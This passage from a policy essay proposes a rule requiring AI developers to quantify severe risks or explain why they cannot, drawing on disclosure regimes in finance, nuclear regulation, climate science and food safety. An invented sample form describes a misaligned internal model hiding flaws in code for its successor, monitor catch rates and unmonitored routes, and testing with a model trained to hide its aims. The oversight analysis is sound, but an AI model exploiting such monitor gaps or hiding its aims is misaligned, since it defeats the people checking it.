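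American courts had far more effect on the organisations they dealt with. They struck down the SEC's regulation and made the NRC write an assessment it had refused to write. But courts act only when somebody sues, and judges are not specialists. They mostly deferred to agencies on technical questions, and they let the NRC withhold the evidence from its critics.

OMB reads the analysis before a regulation takes effect and specialises in this kind of work, so it has the power, expertise and access that the others partly lack. But it has little reason to reject a weak excuse for a missing number in a regulation that the president wants.

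METR understands AI models better than any court or shareholder, and has seen evidence that Anthropic kept from the public. Its main weakness is that it depends on invitations and cannot stop a release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its pilot review in early 2026, which covered the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. The pilot showed that an outside specialist who works with several developers can find out whether they mean the same thing by "low", which is impossible from their published reports alone.

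The EU's AI Office can demand nearly complete reports and keep a model off the market, but it is short of staff. METR's expertise would complement the Office's powers well, provided METR or a similar body worked for the regulator and not at the company's invitation.

### When disclosure changes behaviour

Research on other disclosure rules helps explain these differences. Fung and colleagues reviewed the evidence on eight American policies and judged three highly effective, three moderately effective and two ineffective. Disclosure worked when people used the information in a decision they were already making, and the disclosing organisation noticed their choices and responded. In Los Angeles, restaurants post a hygiene grade at the entrance, where customers decide whether to go in. Studies found that restaurants with a C lost revenue and that hygiene improved.

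Explanations under the British code failed at the start of this process, because a company's reason for not having an audit committee rarely affected investors' judgment of whether its shares would make money. Environmental statements failed later on. Opponents used them eagerly, but agencies that feared lawsuits wrote longer statements rather than more accurate forecasts.

Mortgage disclosure, one of the three highly effective policies, is a better model for AI than restaurant grades because it doesn't depend on the general public. American banks report their home loans by the borrower's race, gender and income. Advocacy groups use this data to build cases against particular banks and negotiate with them, and regulators use it to enforce fair-lending rules. The data affected banks' decisions most during mergers and acquisitions, and hardly at all in their daily business. The equivalent moment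 for an AI developer is just before it releases a model or starts using the model heavily in its own research.

Timing also explains one of the failures. Companies have to give notice of plant closures and mass layoffs, but they have already decided by then, so the notice has little effect. The NRC's assessment of Diablo Canyon came after PG&E had its licence, and METR's first review of automated research came after Anthropic had a stronger model.

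A disclosure requirement can sometimes change what companies do before anyone reads the disclosures. Weil and colleagues report that when the government required chemical companies to disclose toxic pollution, some began cutting it before the public or press had reacted. Something similar may be happening with Provision 29, the British requirement that boards declare whether their controls worked. In the latest FRC review, 92 of 100 companies reported preparing for it, although the first declarations are not due until 2027. Both duties make an organisation find out things about itself that it might not like. A duty to explain a missing number does this only if the company has to attempt an estimate first.

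Fung and colleagues also list six conditions under which disclosure works best, and frontier AI clearly fails two of them. One is that people agree on how to measure improvement, which they do not for loss of control. The other is that uneven results are acceptable. Congress banned lead in petrol rather than requiring labels and letting drivers choose, because labels would have left some communities more exposed than others to a metal that can damage children's brains. Disclosure by AI developers would have similarly uneven results. If eleven developers improved their safeguards and a twelfth did not, everyone would still be exposed to the twelfth's models. This is a strong reason to use the two-part rule alongside limits on what companies may release, not in place of them.

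Regulators also seldom find out whether readers understand disclosures. In *How Effective Are Federally Mandated Information Disclosures?*, Fraas and Lutter (2016) examined major US regulations from 2008 to 2013 and found that agencies rarely based disclosure requirements on controlled studies of comprehension. For AI risk, such a study would be inexpensive. A regulator could give one group of reviewers a rating of "very low" and another a range with reasons, then compare how many errors each group found in the same underlying analysis.

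### How frontier AI differs

The small number of developers makes close reading practical, but it may also make imitation more important. Shrives and Brennan draw on institutional theory, which predicts that organisations copy respected peers when they are unsure what to do. AI developers have only a handful of peers to copy, while British companies had hundreds. If the first large AI company published a range for each risk, others might feel obliged to do the same. If it declined to give ranges, the wording of its explanation could become standard across the industry.

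AI changes quickly, which weakens the comparison with environmental statements in particular. A valley stays much the same during a two-year agency study, but an AI company may replace its best model before a reviewer has finished assessing the old one. Disclosure rules also become less effective over time unless their designers let them evolve, and a list of approved tests for AI models could be out of date within months. However, the speed also means that forecasts can be checked sooner. British shareholders had to wait years to see whether a company would keep its promise to comply. If an AI developer promises an estimate "after the March incident reports", reviewers can check in April whether it provided one.

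AI is much closer to the nuclear cases than to corporate governance in its need for secrecy, because corporate governance explanations contain almost nothing dangerous. But the NRC withheld information mainly to keep it from attackers, while Anthropic redacted its pilot report both to avoid helping people misuse its models and to protect commercially sensitive information where it saw no matching public benefit. A regulator might readily accept the security reason but want to judge the commercial one itself, since the company has an obvious interest in keeping that information private.

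Shareholders are poor judges of AI risk because AI can harm people outside the company. The two American systems are a better guide, since both exist to make a decision-maker consider people who have no part in the decision. But an AI developer has more reason than the Forest Service to use every method in the table of evasions. A developer that explains away a risk keeps the revenue from the model, whereas the Forest Service would not have earned a share of the ski resort's profits.

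## A draft of the rule, applied to one risk

If a rule only told AI developers to "quantify or explain", they could still use most of the evasions seen in other fields. The eight clauses below are a stricter draft, written for illustration and not taken from any existing proposal. They assume a regulator that can send back a poor assessment, and they apply before a developer releases a model or starts using it heavily in its own work.

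### The clauses

1. The company lists every severe risk that it, the law or another frontier developer has identified. If it doesn't assess one of them, it explains why. Cohere left autonomous models out of its framework, so a rule limited to the risks that Cohere chose to assess would not have covered them.
2. For each risk, the company describes how the harm could happen, the evidence on its likelihood and severity, which safeguards apply and where they don't, the best argument against its own view, and what would prove it wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) never told its critics whether it had modelled a fire at Diablo Canyon or had judged one implausible.
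3. The company gives probability and severity as ranges and shows how it reached them. If it uses a word such as "low" for a probability, it prints a range beside the word, from a scale that all companies share. It rates the quality of its evidence separately. Two reasonable readings of the words in Anthropic's August report gave totals that differed by a factor of 60.
4. The company may leave out a number for only three reasons: the experts it asked gave answers too far apart to guide a decision, the answer depends mainly on one assumption that nobody can yet test, or the number would help an attacker. It reports what it tried. If it withdraws a published number, it says what was wrong with it. The most common specific reason in the EPA's analyses, a lack of time, money or resources, is not on the list.
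5. A company that gives no probability gives an upper bound, or the break-even probability for the strongest safeguard it has decided against. It says whether it thinks the true probability is higher or lower, and why. The EPA did a break-even analysis in only three of the eight cases where one would have been most useful.
6. The company names the evidence that would allow an estimate, and a date by which it will publish either an estimate or a new explanation. Many British companies gave no date for complying with the governance code, and some repeated the same poor explanation for years.
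7. A senior officer signs the assessment by name, confirms that the company did the work it describes, and states how staff checked that the safeguards were running. Anthropic's filters were off on its contractors' platforms for eleven months.
8. A reviewer chosen by the regulator reads the full assessment, including anything the company removed from the public version, and publishes an opinion before the model's release. The company may take dangerous details out of the opinion but may not change its conclusions. METR's first review of automated research came after Anthropic had a stronger model, and Anthropic could have blocked it.

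### Why a word needs a range beside it

Clause 3 borrows from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives report authors two scales. They use the first to rate their confidence in a finding, from "very low" to "very high", based on how good and how consistent the evidence is. This rating is not a probability. Where the evidence allows, they also use a second scale to state how likely an outcome is, in words with fixed probability ranges. For example, "very unlikely" means 0 to 10%.

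When Anthropic became more uncertain about misalignment in August, it could have used two such scales to keep its rating at "very low" while reporting less confidence in that rating.

Definitions do little good in a separate table, however. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probability each was meant to convey. One group had no guidance, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw either the official range or a narrower one next to each probability phrase. The share of estimates outside the official definitions was 53% without ranges in the text and 41% with them. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33% without ranges and 17% with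 them, so many readers still placed it well above 10% even when they saw a range.

A much larger study in 2014 found the same pattern. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight IPCC sentences, with either a link to the table or ranges in the text. On average, the public read "very unlikely" as 41%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). Putting ranges in the text raised the share of estimates that matched the definitions from 27% to 40%, according to *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019). People who had only the link opened the table one time in eight.

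Wintle and colleagues suspected that the IPCC's ranges were part of the problem, because they overlap. "Unlikely" covers 0 to 33%, which includes the whole range for "very unlikely". In their experiment, 924 people read sentences from US intelligence reports, which use ranges that don't overlap. On average, people's answers overlapped with the official range by 66% when the range was in brackets beside the word, and by 32% when they saw no numbers. A link to a table, or a pop-up that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, helped much less than the brackets.

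The words may not be necessary. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment with 1,202 people in which ranges alone and words with ranges both did better than words alone. The draft allows words mainly because journalists and executives will use them anyway.

Most of these participants were members of the public, but specialists, who would be the main readers of an AI risk assessment, also disagree about what the words mean. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) points out that American and British intelligence organisations gave different ranges for every phrase in their official lists.

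The IPCC's scale would need narrower bands at the low end for AI, because its lowest band is 0 to 1%. The hypothetical $200 million safeguard was worth its cost at any annual probability above 0.04%, so a developer that rated the risk "0 to 1%" would not know whether to adopt it. The draft could define "low" as 0.1% to 1% a year, "very low" as 0.01% to 0.1%, and "extremely low" as anything less.

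None of these experiments tested how people read words for such small probabilities. The closest evidence comes from medicine labels. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* reports that 120 patients taking statins estimated the chance of a "rare" side effect at 18% on average, compared with 2.1% when they saw the equivalent number. Readers tend to overestimate small probabilities described only in words, so a company with good evidence that a risk is tiny has its own reason to publish the range.

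### When the evidence is poor

The IPCC lets its authors make less precise statements when the evidence is weaker. If they know little about a process, they describe the evidence and explain what the outcome depends on. If they know only the direction or rough size of an effect, they state that and add a confidence rating where they can. They give a probability for an event only when their confidence is high. Under that approach, Anthropic would likely give no probability for misalignment.

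The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, expects more. In *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) recommend that assessors express as much of their uncertainty as possible as a probability, even if only as a wide range based on expert judgement. For anything they leave out of the probability, assessors must state which part of the assessment it affects, why they could not quantify it, what they have assumed about it, and what would make it quantifiable.

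EFSA's assessors also may not describe an unquantified uncertainty as "negligible", "minor" or "unlikely". If they know enough to call it minor, they know something about its size and should include it in the estimate. This argument rules out the NRC's position on Diablo Canyon, which was that the probability of a damaging attack was "very low" but that nobody could reliably quantify it. If the NRC's staff were confident that the probability was below 10%, they could have published that.

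Benford and colleagues suggest that assessors who feel unable to choose a range start with 0 to 100% and remove any values they don't find credible. If they can't remove anything, they report the answer as unknown. A company that reported this about loss of control would be admitting that it could not rule out a near-certain catastrophe, and a regulator would have good reason to stop it from going ahead.

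The draft is closer to EFSA's approach than to the IPCC's, but it lets a company withhold a probability. EFSA's method needs at least some relevant evidence, and a range given without any would be invented. The bound or break-even figure in clause 5 is a compromise that shows what the company's decision implies about the risk without requiring a full estimate.

### The form, filled in twice

In February 2026, Anthropic summarised the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in a table with entries for the model, its use, the safeguards, the outlook and the overall rating. The form in this section instead has an entry for each clause of the draft rule. It covers the risk that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe while a company's own staff are using it. The company, its tests and the figures are invented.

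| Clause | Filled in badly | Filled in well |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk | We assess misalignment. Other loss-of-control risks are out of scope. | We assess the chance that in 2027 a model working inside the company takes an action nobody authorised and causes at least 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A separate form covers models that customers use. |
| 2. Assessment | Our models undergo rigorous testing, and several layers of monitoring protect our systems. We have seen no evidence of dangerous goals. | The likeliest route is a hidden flaw in code that the model writes for its successor. We planted 400 such flaws, and our monitor caught 352 (88%; 95% interval 84% to 91%). It does not cover three research systems. Critics argue that a model could hide flaws better than we did. If we find one flaw that the model hid on purpose, this assessment no longer holds. |
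| 3. Ratings | Very low. | Damage: $1 billion to $2 trillion, with an average of about $200 billion. Probability: none given. Quality of evidence: poor. |
| 4. Reason for no number | The science does not yet permit a reliable figure. | We asked eight employees and four outside specialists for a probability. They answered separately, discussed their answers and answered again. The final answers ran from 0.002% to 4%. |
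| 5. Bound or break-even | Not applicable. | We had decided against having a person approve every change the model makes to training code. Approval would cost $12 million a year and remove perhaps 30% of the risk, so it breaks even at 0.02%. Eight of the 12 answers were higher than that. We will introduce it on 1 March. |
| 6. Next estimate | We will continue to follow research in this area. | By 30 June we will repeat the test with a model trained to hide its aims. By 31 August we will publish an estimate or the new spread of answers. |
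| 7. Officer | Approved by the safety team. | Signed by the head of security, by name. On 14 January staff sent a test request through all 41 routes to the model. The monitor recorded 38 of them. |
| 8. Reviewer | An outside expert supports our approach. | The reviewer saw everything, including the names of the three unmonitored systems. The opinion accepts our reason for giving no probability, but expects the monitor to catch only 60% to 85% of real flaws. |

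In the good version, the company changed a decision because of the break-even calculation, though neither version gives a probability. The company also specified the harm and the year, so people could later agree on whether the event had happened. Anyone can check in September whether it published what it promised.

A regulator could send back the bad version without knowing much about AI, because "very low" has no range, the reason is not on the list and there is no date. The assessment itself would be harder to reject because it mentions tests and safeguards, and a company could extend it to 20 pages without adding a fact that anyone could check.

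A cleverer company would write "very low (0.01% to 0.1% a year), in the judgement of our safety team". Giving a number would exempt it from providing a reason, a bound or a date. It would still have to show how it reached the range, and the reviewer could point out that it had asked nobody outside the company. But a company could ask 12 like-minded people, record their answers carefully and publish a narrow range that looked well supported. This is the weakest point of the draft, because only a reviewer who knows the subject well could effectively challenge such a range.

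### Objections

A small developer may have only a few safety staff and no budget for a panel of experts. EFSA faced similar complaints about time and resources. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson et al., 2018) reports that every EFSA panel and unit tested the draft guidance in a one-year trial. The final version lets assessors choose anything from a quick group judgement in an ordinary meeting to a formal study. An AI developer could do the same. If the 12 experts in the good form each worked for two days at $2,000 a day, they would cost $48,000.

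The outside review would probably cost more, and it would also take up the company's time. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions for one section of one report. The regulator could pay the reviewers, which would also make them more independent. It could exempt developers whose models are well behind the frontier, but it shouldn't base the exemption on revenue, because a small company's model can do as much harm as a large company's.

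Another objection is that a full assessment could reveal dangerous details. A probability will rarely help an attacker, but the reasoning behind it might. Publishing the names of the three unmonitored systems in the good form would be risky, so the company gave them only to the reviewer. If the risk is misalignment, the attacker could even be a later model that had read the published form during its training.

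METR has worked in a similar way. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR used a version of Anthropic's report that included five passages missing from the public one, and tried to indicate where its conclusions depended on non-public evidence. A company could still remove so much that the public had to take the conclusion on trust, as happened with METR's November study. The draft rule doesn't prevent this, but it ensures that someone the company did not choose has read the missing material.

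Lawyers may object that a published number is easier to use against the company than a word. Ho and colleagues note that legal explanations of "reasonable doubt" tend to use other vague phrases, such as "firmly convinced", partly because a figure like 90% might make people more accountable and expose their errors. This is a serious problem for the draft, because a company that fears lawsuits will choose the widest range and the vaguest reason it can.

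Lawmakers could reduce the problem by protecting any company whose estimate turned out to be wrong, if it recorded how it reached the estimate and did not hide contrary evidence. California's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith already provides part of this protection. A bare "very low" should get no such protection, so that vague wording carries more legal risk than a documented estimate. An officer who had to certify that a risk was low would want "low" to be as vague as possible, so clause 7 has the officer certify only facts, such as whether the experts answered and whether the monitor was running.

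Finally, a published number may anchor readers, keeping their estimates close to it whatever they learn later. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts' estimates can also stay too close to earlier ones, and that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that people write down their own estimates before any discussion, as the experts in the good form did. A company could also withhold last year's figure from its experts until they have answered.

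Words also influence readers, and less predictably. *Association between Risk Communication Format and Perceived Risk of Adverse Events* reports a survey of 939 American adults who read about the side effects of COVID-19 vaccines. Those who read the risks in words gave higher estimates than those who read numbers, by about 5 percentage points for inflammation of the heart muscle, and their estimates varied more. So printing the quality of the evidence next to a number is a better response to anchoring than replacing the number with a word.

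### Mandatory numbers and free choice of format

The invented company would have published something quite different under the two main alternatives to comply or explain.

| | Mandatory numbers | Free choice of format | The draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company would publish about probability | A figure such as 0.1% a year | "Very low" | The spread of 12 answers and a break-even figure of 0.02% |
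| Easiest way to comply without doing the work | Invent a figure | Write one word | Invent a range and a method to support it |
| What the regulator has to judge | Whether a figure is there | Very little | Whether the reasons and methods are sound |

Mandatory numbers are by far the easiest of the three to enforce, because a regulator can see immediately when a figure is missing. They also let outsiders add up risks and compare companies. But a single figure of 0.1% would hide that the company's experts disagreed by a factor of 2,000. A regulator could demand the full range, and for this company "0.002% to 4%" would be nearly as informative as what the draft rule would produce, which would mainly add the break-even figure and the date of the next estimate.

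Letting companies choose the format burdens them the least and allows them to use whatever method suits the risk. But the company could then keep filing the bad version of the form indefinitely. Under the EU Code, it would at least have to give the AI Office a justification.

The best choice may differ between risks. For common cybercrime, estimates can start from past losses and published models, so a regulator could require a range. It could do this under the draft rule by no longer accepting expert disagreement as a reason for not giving one. For misalignment, requiring figures would mostly produce guesses, and an account of the disagreement would be more useful until better tests exist.
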